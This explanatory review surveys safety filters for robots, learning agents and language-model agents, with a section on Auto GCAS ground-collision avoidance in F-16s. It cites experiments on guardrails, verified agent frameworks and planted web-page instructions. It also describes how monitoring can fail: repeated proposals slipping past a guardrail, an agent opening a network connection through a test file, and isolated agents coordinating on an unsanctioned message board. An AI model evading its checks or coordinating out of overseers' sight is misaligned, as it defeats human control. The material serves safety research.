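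Occasional large errors can matter even when the median error is small. A network that read object positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for the bystander objects, but one reading in ten was off by 3.4 mm or more. With this network, the filter kept 6.5 points less of its gain than it did with more even random errors of about the same median. Errors in the physics also mattered. On LIBERO-10, changing the friction in the filter's copy by 10 percent reduced correct choices to between 64 and 69 percent, lower than with a position error of 9 mm.

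Learned models did poorly as substitutes for the simulator. Bolla trained networks to predict whether a movement would break a rule. Across all situations, the networks ranked dangerous cases above safe ones up to 86 percent of the time. When comparing the 16 movements available in the same situation, they did so only 55 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A network that received no information about the movement also scored 86 percent across all situations. So a learned filter can score well by recognizing dangerous situations, even if it can't tell which movements are dangerous. The networks had few chances to learn to tell movements apart, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe ones.

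For π0.5, a simpler filter that tried only the two lifting motions came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, so much of the benefit didn't require choosing among the policy's movements. Neither version is ready for a real robot. When a proposal was unsafe, the full search took 5 to 8 seconds on Bolla's computer, but the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

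### Sharing the planner's model

Using the planner's world model for the filter saves training, and the filter can still reduce failures. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others. The policy had been trained to lift the block, with a penalty for knocking the others over. The filter used the policy's world model to learn only how to avoid knocking them over, and it reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent of 50 runs. The policy had sometimes incurred the penalty while earning the reward for lifting. A filter can correct that even with the same world model, because its value function doesn't include that reward.

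A shared model does not help when the policy's mistake comes from the model itself. In the maze, the planner's latent does not represent the block, so the planner steers into it, and a filter on the same latent is worst at detecting these actions. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous action in one decision out of 100. If the filter accepted 2 percent of dangerous actions whatever their cause, it would let one through in every 5,000 decisions. If all the dangerous proposals involve the block, the filter on the planner's latent accepts 15 percent of them, or about one in every 650 decisions. A filter on the separate encoder accepts 3 percent, or about one in every 3,400 decisions.

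A separate model must also be good enough to act on. The kinematic filter on the race car was entirely independent of the planner, and it caused more crashes than it prevented.

A filter that shares the planner's model can still get some outside evidence by checking predictions against new observations, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. But the shared encoder processes those observations, so the prediction error doesn't reflect anything the encoder discards. In their world model, the encoder also receives the prediction as an input, which may make the predicted and observed latents more similar.

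Even the separate encoder in the maze was only partly independent of the planner's world model. It learned from the same episodes and received the same images, so both could miss a hazard that was absent from those episodes or hidden from the camera.

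## Training experiments: planners that learn alongside a filter

Most of the robot experiments above added a filter to a finished planner. Engineers can also run the filter while the planner is still learning by trial and reward. This prevents accidents during training and lets the planner adapt to the filter's corrections, but it also changes what the planner learns.

### The filtered world

In state *s*, the policy proposes an action *a*, and the filter turns it into *F(s, a)*, which the robot carries out. The policy then learns from the state and reward that follow, so the filter is in effect part of the environment the policy trains in.

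The robot 1 m from the wall has a filter that limits its approach to 1 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1 m/s or 3 m/s, the robot approaches at 1 m/s, so both proposals earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favor the safe proposal. If the policy learns to propose 3 m/s and an engineer later removes the filter, the robot hits the wall. A policy is dependent on its filter if it performs well with the filter and badly without it.

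### Removing the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), partly to find out whether policies come to depend on the filter. The policies had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Of the four filter designs, two switched to a backup controller when necessary, and two made the smallest correction that met a barrier condition. Each pair included one design with a safe set defined in advance and one that simulated a backup policy instead. The policies were trained with either PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent actions, or SAC, which also reuses older experience and encourages varied actions.

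The researchers repeated each setup with ten random seeds and ran every finished policy 100 times, with the filter on and off. They counted a large drop in reward and success without the filter as dependence. These are the success rates for PPO with a filter that simulated a backup controller and switched to it when necessary:

| Task | Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Filter only | 100% | 100% |
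| Pendulum | Filter and penalty for interventions | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Filter and penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Filter and penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Even within a single setup, dependence varied with the random seed. It was more common with PPO than with SAC, and less likely when interventions reduced the policy's reward. Training PPO on the filter's corrected actions as if the policy had proposed them backfired. The pendulum stayed up for all 200 steps with the filter but for only 65 on average without it.

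Success rates may not show how much a policy relies on its filter. In 2D docking with a backup controller and a safe set defined in advance, PPO policies trained without a penalty docked in 85 percent of runs with the filter and 83 percent without it. The filter intervened 242 times in an average run of 349 steps for these policies, but only about once per run for policies trained with the penalty.

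This difference matters even if the filter stays in place. If a filter with a slightly wrong model accepted 2 percent of dangerous proposals, whatever their kind, policies trained without the penalty would get about five dangerous actions through per run, while those trained with the penalty would get about one through every 45 runs.

### Adding a safety reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a barrier-function filter with a reward for safe proposals. The reward has two parts. One is the amount by which a proposal misses the barrier condition, as a negative number. The other is

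exp(−*c*²/σ²) − 1

where *c* is the size of the filter's correction and σ is a constant, 0.5 in their navigation test. For the robot at the wall, a proposal of 3 m/s misses the condition by 2 and needs a correction of 2, so it scores about −2 − 1 = −3. A proposal of 1 m/s scores zero. The two proposals no longer earn the same reward, although the robot moves identically.

They tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

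| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, policies trained with the filter alone did worse than policies trained with no safety measure. Policies trained with both the filter and the safety reward lost only about six percentage points. The reward seems to account for nearly all of that improvement, since training with it alone gave almost the same result.

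The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's velocity. Policies trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded in 99.0 percent of layouts when tested with the filter and 91.7 percent without it, compared with 87.6 percent for policies trained with the reward alone. But the paper reports only one success rate for each method, and Hamilton and colleagues found that results can vary a lot between random seeds.

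The noise also made the filter's model slightly wrong, because the model left it out. However, the noise did not depend on the robot's actions, so the policy couldn't learn to produce a harmful error. It could learn to do so if the error grew with the size of a move or occurred only in certain places.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way. For obstacle avoidance, the training filter treated the robot as a point moving in a plane, while the simulator modeled its whole body. They then ran the robot without a filter, so the crude model could affect its behavior only through what the policy had learned.

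### When training under a filter costs nothing

A dependent policy may still perform very well as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the policy and filter together can do as well as any safe policy, though an unsafe policy might earn more. If training brings the policy within ε of the highest reward achievable in the filtered world, the policy and filter together come within ε of the highest reward any safe policy could earn.

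The theorem requires a perfect filter. Let Ω be the largest control-invariant set of the real system that contains no failures. In every state in Ω, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

- It outputs only actions after which the real system is certain to stay in Ω.
- It leaves every such action unchanged.

Every training run must also start in Ω. The system, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. After training, the policy must run with the same filter. (There are also some technical conditions on the sets and functions.)

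The proof compares the actions available in the filtered world and the real one. A perfect filter leaves safe proposals unchanged and never outputs an unsafe action, so it can output every safe action and nothing else. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered world is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in the real one. This is true in every state, so the highest achievable long-term reward is the same.

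Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two filters. The first simulated a fallback maneuver after each proposal to check that the car could still stop safely. In five training runs on each of two tasks, no policy broke a safety rule while training with this filter. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods that used no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered methods did.

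### If the filter's model is wrong

Most of the proof still works for an imperfect filter that doesn't change over time, but the conclusion changes. Successful training finds the best policy among those that use only actions the filter can output, whether or not those actions are safe.

For example, suppose the robot on the track is at position 0.7, with a limit at 1. In the filter's model, the robot moves exactly as far as commanded, so the filter permits commanded moves of up to 0.3. If the reward increases with distance along the track, the policy learns to command a move of 0.3.

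- If the robot really moves 0.8 times as far as commanded, it reaches 0.94. The filter has blocked safe moves of up to 0.375, so the policy loses some reward but the robot stays safe.
- If the robot really moves 1.2 times as far, it reaches 1.06 and breaks the limit. The largest safe move was 0.25.

Training can thus lead a policy to the filter's errors much as a planner's search does, through experience of which proposals earn the most.

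Whether this happens depends on the penalty for a crash during training. Suppose braking late earns the car one extra point per trip, a fraction *p* of training trips are on wet roads, where late braking causes a crash, and each crash subtracts *C* points. If the policy can't tell wet roads from dry ones, braking late increases its average reward whenever *pC* is less than 1. If 1 percent of trips are on wet roads, the penalty must exceed 100 points for the policy to learn to brake early. If the reward includes no penalty for crashes, the policy always brakes late. The same happens with any penalty if the training simulator shares the filter's error and simulates every road as dry, because no crash occurs in training.

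This creates a problem for designs that leave safety entirely to the filter. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a policy on the task reward alone, so that safety and performance don't compete during training. That is an advantage if the filter is right, but the reward gives the policy no direct reason to avoid a dangerous action that the filter accepts. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem for their setting and write that it is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

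Their filter keeps learning alongside the policy, from a record that includes unsafe and nearly unsafe moments. If the policy finds an unsafe action that the filter wrongly accepts, the resulting accident can help correct the filter. On a simulated humanoid that had to keep clear of a protected area while walking, the method reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the reward earned without a filter. This can work only if the accident happens in training, which requires a simulator that reproduces the danger.

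Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent the policy from reaching errors in the first place. They train the filter inside a learned model and treat places where the model is uncertain as failures. The policy then trains under this filter and collects new data, which improve the model and make the next filter less restrictive. In tests on a cart-pole system and a simulated walker, this reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. They state that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate where its estimated uncertainty is low.

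### Exploitation by an opponent

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study policies that are "minimally exploitable" by an opponent in a game. A policy's exploitability is how far its result can fall below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best possible strategy against it. This is different from a policy exploiting errors in its own filter.

Wu and colleagues simulated a game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained game-playing policies with the filter in place. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, meaning neither player could gain by switching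 to another safe policy.

Robots trained under the learned filter still broke a safety rule in 10 percent of games, but they won 76.5 percent, more than robots trained by any other method. The strongest opponent tested had a net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) of 0.11 against them, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against the others. Adding the filter to the other policies only after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the policies repeatedly proposing actions the filter had to correct.

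The 0.11 figure may understate exploitability, since the opponents came from a fixed pool and none had trained specifically to beat the finished policy. In the formal game, a player also wins when the other breaks a safety rule, so an opponent could profit from driving the robot into a situation that its filter misjudges. Wu and colleagues leave the theory of imperfect filters open.

Outside games, *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a sequence of goals, each legitimate on its own, can bring a humanoid robot into states its safety filter cannot handle.

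### The missing experiment

Researchers still largely haven't tested whether training steers a policy into its own filter's errors. None of these studies trained the same policy under a correct filter and under one with a known error, then compared how often the two resulting policies' dangerous proposals got through.

The closest evidence comes from *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), which trained drone policies to follow a figure-eight that went slightly beyond the permitted area. A predictive filter corrected the policies' actions using a simplified model and a bound on that model's error. For each correction, the policies lost reward in proportion to the square of its size.

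In the first set of simulations, the filter's model was very accurate. Policies trained with a small penalty weight of 0.1 scored 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter on, but only 11.2 without it. Policies trained with a weight of 10 scored 210.7 either way, although they still broke some limits without the filter. During training, violations occurred on about 0.2 percent of steps whatever the weight.

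For the tests on a real drone, the filter used a cruder, linear model. The researchers measured errors as large as 0.1267, but because of outliers they set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. They trained these policies in a more realistic simulator with added noise. Violations now occurred on 11.9 percent of training steps with a penalty weight of 0.1, 6.3 percent with a weight of 1, and 2.7 percent with 10.

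One would expect this pattern if policies that rely more on a filter also run into its errors more often. But each figure is an average of five training runs, and the spread between runs was about as large as the differences between the averages. The filter's soft constraints and the noise could also have caused violations. A higher penalty may simply have made the policies more cautious.

Researchers could run a direct test in simulation. For example, they could train some policies on a track where the robot moves 1.2 times as far as the filter predicts, and others where the prediction is correct, with and without a penalty for accidents. They could then measure how often the filter accepts a dangerous action at the start and end of training. If the rate rose only when the filter's predictions were wrong, and mainly when accidents carried no penalty, that would be strong evidence that training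 had led the policy to the filter's errors.

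## Tests on language-model agents with predictive guardrails

A language-model agent acts by clicking buttons, running commands and calling tools, so its safety filter, which developers call a guardrail, has to predict events in software. In a predictive guardrail, a second model receives the task, the recent history, the safety rules and the proposed action, then predicts what the action will lead to and which rules it would break. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action and sends the agent the reason. The agent then proposes another action, which goes through the same check. Scientist AI would be a much more capable guardrail of this kind.

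A robot's designer can measure the filter's error in meters and add a margin, but software has no agreed equivalent. Suppose a guardrail predicts that a command will delete the folder "build-old", and the command deletes "build" instead. The names differ by four characters, but deleting "build-old" may be harmless, while deleting "build" may destroy a month's work.

Engineers can compare the embeddings of two outcomes, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, but outcomes with similar embeddings may not be equally safe. Neither of the predictive guardrails below has the bounds that a margin or a tube requires, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

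### Large and small predictors

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop or a browser. In one example, an agent has to get a project's code running and does so by changing the operating system's own version of Python. The code runs, but package managers and services that depend on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the system. A guardrail that judged only the immediate effect would probably allow the change.

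SafePred's predictor is a language model that predicts in words what an action will change on the screen and what its long-term effect will be, such as whether it creates an obstacle that the agent cannot undo. The predictor doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations of software unreliable. A fixed rule converts the predicted violations into a risk score. When SafePred blocks an action, the agent also revises its plan for the rest of the task.

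The tests of SafePred used a GPT-4o agent, with the larger model Qwen3-Max as the predictor, on the benchmarks OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks that includes both attacks and opportunities for the agent to cause harm by mistake. WASP tests whether instructions an attacker has planted on a web page can mislead the agent. The comparison guardrail also used Qwen3-Max but judged only the current situation.

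| | Followed the rules, OS-Harm | Completed the task, OS-Harm | Followed the rules, WASP | Completed the task, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| Guardrail without prediction | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

The evidence is weaker for delayed dangers, which are the main reason for a guardrail to predict consequences. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved such dangers. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail, in 41 with the comparison guardrail, and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 when its prompt included a general safety instruction, but it then completed only one task.

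The choice of predictor affected task completion more than safety. With six predictors, the agent followed the rules in 92 to 99 percent of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19 to 38 percent. Smaller models without special training often classified reasonable exploration as dangerous, so the guardrail blocked too much. Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. With this predictor, the agent followed the rules in 94 percent of tasks and completed 23 percent, barely more than it completed without a guardrail. The 94 percent may be too favorable, because the training examples also came from OS-Harm.

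SafePred also made the average task take three times as long. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the large predictor with a much smaller one. A language model with 4 billion parameters converts each observation and action into a list of 2,560 numbers. A small network then updates a summary of the run and predicts how the proposed action will change it. The summary has a fixed size, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the run has lasted. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check in the same tests.

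DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted summary. The first estimates whether the action will cause immediate damage. The second estimates whether the run is heading toward damage, for example when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the dangerous action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, and 0.26 three steps before. DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps so that weak signs can add up.

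Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up gradually. On new runs from that collection, it intervened in 96 percent of the unsafe runs (26 of 27) and 4 percent of the safe ones (1 of 27). On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it intervened in 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 percent of safe ones. They had set the thresholds by conformal prediction on safe SafetyDrift runs, so the rates on the other benchmarks were not guaranteed.

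On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first dangerous action. Its training labels marked no step that early as risky, so it may partly be recognizing dangerous kinds of tasks, much as Bolla's networks recognized dangerous situations without distinguishing between the movements.

Lin and colleagues also ran several guardrails alongside a working agent based on GPT-5.1. Of 48 dangerous cases, 9 ended safely without a guardrail, 20 with SafePred and 35 with DreamGuard. Of 52 harmless tasks, the agent completed 49 without a guardrail, 35 with SafePred and 47 with DreamGuard. A small predictor can therefore do better than a large one if it has learned the right things. Without its training on risk labels, DreamGuard caught 64 percent of unsafe runs on one benchmark, down from 77 percent, and intervened before the first dangerous action in 10 percent, down from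 35 percent. In the maze, too, the filter did best with an encoder trained only on safety labels.

### Advice and vetoes

A guardrail can give its prediction to the agent as advice or use it to veto actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three levels of involvement:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
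- With advice, the agent can request a prediction and is free to ignore it.
- With a veto, the guardrail checks actions before they run, blocks the ones it considers too risky and returns them for revision.

In the main tests, the same language model served as agent and predictor. One test environment, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), consists of digital workflows such as filing a compliance report. Its rules specify which tools and records the agent may use and what information it may pass on. The safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and the completion score gives partial credit. The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. These are the scores for the digital workflows:

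| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, veto | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

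The veto improved safety for all four agents, but advice had no consistent effect. Small differences may be due to chance, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate baselines without prediction. The veto's gains for Qwen, GLM and GPT are much larger than this 2-point spread, but Gemini's is only slightly larger. The veto lowered task completion by 8 points for GLM and almost 5 for GPT.

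In the household tasks, the veto raised the share that Gemini completed safely from 20 to 33 percent. GLM's share fell from 28 to 21 percent, and the other two models' shares changed little. Even GLM's fall may be chance, since GPT-5.6-Terra completed 27.5 percent safely when advice was unavailable and 22 percent when it was available, although it never requested any.

With the veto checking actions, an average digital task used about 850,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 6.3 times as many as without prediction. A household task used about 141,000, or 3.2 times as many.

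Advice may have helped so little because agents rarely turned it into a safer action. In the digital workflows, they asked for advice in 25 to 47 percent of runs. They changed the proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20 percent, depending on the model.

Using a different model as the predictor did not remove the tradeoff. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and Gemini-3.7-Flash as the predictor, advice lowered the safety score from 78.8 to 72.9, and the veto raised it to 81.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, the scores were 77.4 without prediction, 72.6 with advice and 81.1 with the veto. In both cases the veto lowered task completion by about 1 to 2.5 points and raised safety by 3 to 4 points, compared with 8 when Qwen checked its own actions. Separate models helped in some of the robot experiments, but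 here any benefit was too small to outweigh other differences between the predictors. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the agent and predictor made the same mistakes.

### Risks several actions ahead

To test the predictions, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs. Each model had to judge whether the proposed action, or a specified later one, would break a rule. Counting the proposed action as the first step, the later action came no later than the sixth step in the digital runs and the third in the household runs.

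Accuracy turned out to be a poor measure of a safety predictor. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous. A predictor that flags two of them and nothing else is 92 percent accurate, even though it misses the other eight. A predictor that flags all ten, along with ten safe actions, is 90 percent accurate. Risk recall, the share of dangerous actions that a predictor flags, is 20 percent for the first and 100 percent for the second.

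For several models, risk recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But one model's recall held up comparatively well, and some others recovered at later steps. Predicting the run one step at a time did not reliably fix the drop. For the sixth action, with the full safety rules available, this method gave Qwen3.5-27B higher accuracy but lower recall than a direct judgment.

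Predicting a dangerous action in advance is hard partly because the predictor must guess what the agent will do before then. If an agent publishes private data in its third action and acknowledges the result in its fourth, only the third counts as dangerous. A guardrail with a veto can still check the third action when the agent proposes it. Failing to predict it matters most if the earlier actions leave no safe way out, as with the car two feet from the wall.

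### Corrupted predictions and exact ones

Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions to see whether agents used their content. In one test, they replaced the explanation of each risk with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a guardrail can improve safety without the agent using a valid prediction.

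The predictions could still have been useful, because the guardrail used the original risk judgment to decide what to block. Only the explanation was missing, so the agent had to find an acceptable action without knowing what was wrong with the last one. This suggests that the explanations mainly helped Qwen complete tasks. With Gemini, removing, replacing or garbling the explanations lowered both scores.

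A harsher test reversed the risk judgment too, so the guardrail blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and accepted those it had predicted to be dangerous. Another test replaced the prediction with a trial run of the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, and the guardrail checked the result. Each cell in the table gives the safety score followed by the completion score.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
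|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Veto with normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Veto with reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
| Veto with trial run | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed guardrail presumably blocked most actions, because most are safe. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a high safety score means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

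The trial run removes most of the model error for the next step, much as Bolla's exact simulator did for robot arms. It raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points over the normal veto, so wrong predictions had probably caused much of Gemini's problem. Qwen and GLM gained nothing, and all three agents still broke rules. A trial run tests one action against the available checks, but it can't ensure that the agent takes the result into account in later decisions.

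Dangerous actions can also get through when an agent keeps proposing actions, because each proposal is another chance for the guardrail to accept one wrongly. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get past the guardrail. In one household run, the agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that action. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed it. The strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

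### Proving what can cross a boundary

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify an agent's framework instead of predicting the consequences of its actions. The framework is the ordinary software that carries out the agent's actions, and the agent can affect the outside world only through it. They fix the types of action the framework accepts, write a policy for the effects it may produce, and prove that it follows the policy for every possible sequence of those actions.

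The proof compares the framework with a simpler abstract machine that provably follows the policy. It has three parts:

1. The framework and the abstract machine start in matching states.
2. Whenever the framework takes a step from a matching state, the abstract machine can take a corresponding step with the same action, and their new states match again.
3. If the abstract machine's step follows the policy, so does the framework's.

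Repeating the second part matches any run of the framework to a run of the abstract machine, so every step of the framework follows the policy. The proof treats the language model as a procedure that may return any permitted type of action, so, like a worst-case tube, it holds for every planner, however capable.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, with four types of action. In the verified version, an agent can read files only inside one workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and the proof checker Dafny verified them.

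The guarantee assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified boundary. An overlooked channel can undermine it, as unmodeled dynamics can in a robot. Suppose an agent may edit a project's test files and call an approved tool that runs the tests. The agent can write a test that opens a network connection, and the framework will record only an approved tool call. The recorded events all follow the policy, just as the readings in the system of Mootz and colleagues were all correct while the hidden variable grew.

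Such channels occur in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts the whole process at the operating-system level, to limit the damage when something bypasses the boundary. They also point out that the guarantee is strong only if the permitted actions are narrow, because the proof rules out very little if one of those actions can run any command.

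The policy itself can also miss a danger. It can refer to actions, their arguments and the state of the system, but not to whether a message to a permitted recipient is truthful. It can even prohibit nothing without anyone noticing. In one test, the policy template had no field for the kind of effect the agent could produce. When the language model writing the policy also had access to the framework's code, it left the nearest field unused. The safety condition was then true because that field was always empty, and the proof passed every check.

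## Record of filters in service on aircraft and cars

Moon and Varshney's verified framework can constrain any language model because the framework is small enough to prove correct. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a similar case for control software in a 2001 paper on the Simplex architecture. A Simplex system normally runs a complex controller and switches to a simple, trusted one when the complex one threatens to cause harm. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

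Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. An unverified program sorts a list, and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a verified version of BubbleSort, a slow but simple method, sorts the list instead. The final output is correct no matter what produced the first attempt, even a person sorting by hand. For 1,000 items, BubbleSort needs about 500,000 comparisons and a fast program about 10,000, while checking the order takes only 999.

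Engineers value simplicity here because simpler programs take less effort to make reliable. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failure as e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. In Sha's model, λ rises in proportion to a program's complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on it. Suppose a team puts all its effort into one complex program and gets 90 percent reliability for a mission. If it splits the effort among three independent versions that vote, each version has a reliability of 0.9³, or 73 percent, and the majority is right only 82 percent of the time. But if it spends half its effort on a core a tenth as complex, the core's failure rate is a fifth of the original program's, and its reliability is 98 percent. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*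 summarizes the argument as saying that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

Sorting is an easy case because the checker can inspect the finished list before anyone uses it. A controller's actions take effect in the physical world, so the switch has to predict their results, and a wrong prediction can make it switch too late.

### Predicting a pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or focus too long on a target, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014.

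The backup policy is a single maneuver in which the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five *g*. To predict the flight path, the system projects the aircraft's present motion through a short delay, then simulates the roll and pull using the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust, and then assumes a straight climb (Skoog, 2009, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*).

The system compares this path with a digital elevation map that the pilot loads before takeoff. It collects the map's elevation points around the projected path, groups them by distance and keeps only the highest in each group. If the predicted pull-up would touch the resulting profile, the system takes control.

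Keeping the highest point is a sound simplification because it never drops a mapped peak inside the scanned area from the profile, though a peak off to one side may cause an unnecessary pull-up. The profile can still be wrong if the map or the GPS position is wrong. For example, if the map lacks a tower or places a ridge too low, the profile has the same error.

Earlier systems for the F-16 relied on altitude, which is a poor guide to whether an aircraft can still pull up. At a constant speed *v* and a pull of *n* times gravity, an aircraft diving at angle γ loses a height of

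(*v*²/*g*) · ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

before it levels off. At 200 m/s and five *g*, it loses about 130 m from a 30-degree dive, 480 m from a 60-degree dive and 910 m from a vertical one, without counting the time to respond and roll. A filter that acted at a fixed 500 m would be too late for the vertical dive and would interfere with every low-level flight. Air Force Magazine nevertheless reported that the program office for another fighter, the F-22, had adopted the automatic recovery with a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

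### A margin that pilots accept

Skoog lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last because of experience with earlier systems. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, with no change in its accident rate. The systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and a warning couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious.

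The engineers therefore used test dives at many angles to measure how close pilots were willing to get to the ground, and found that the limit was about 1.5 seconds from impact. They set Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is late enough that most pilots would not object and normally early enough for the autopilot to avoid the ground. In a dive that loses 640 feet a second, the aircraft descends 160 to 510 feet in that time.

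That fraction of a second has to cover errors in the navigation, the map and the autopilot, which the flight tests set out to measure separately. A tube's designer starts from the possible errors and accepts whatever margin they require. For Auto GCAS, the pilots' habits set the largest acceptable margin, and the engineers had to make the filter's model accurate enough for its errors to fit within that margin.

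Auto GCAS's rule about doing no harm lets it take over only if there is reasonable certainty that the maneuver won't make matters worse, so the pilot stays in control when the system's data are doubtful. Eisele and colleagues made the opposite choice for their learned filter, which treats uncertain places as failures. Leaving the planner in control makes sense if the planner is a trained person who can look out of the window, but it would be dangerous for a planner whose search could lead it to places where the filter's data are poor.

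A pilot can also disable the system or improve on its maneuver. The first pilot it saved joined in the recovery and pulled seven *g*. Air Force Magazine reported that he recovered at 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the automatic pull-up alone.

### Saves and losses

The flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95 percent confidence, but only for dives like the ones the test pilots flew.

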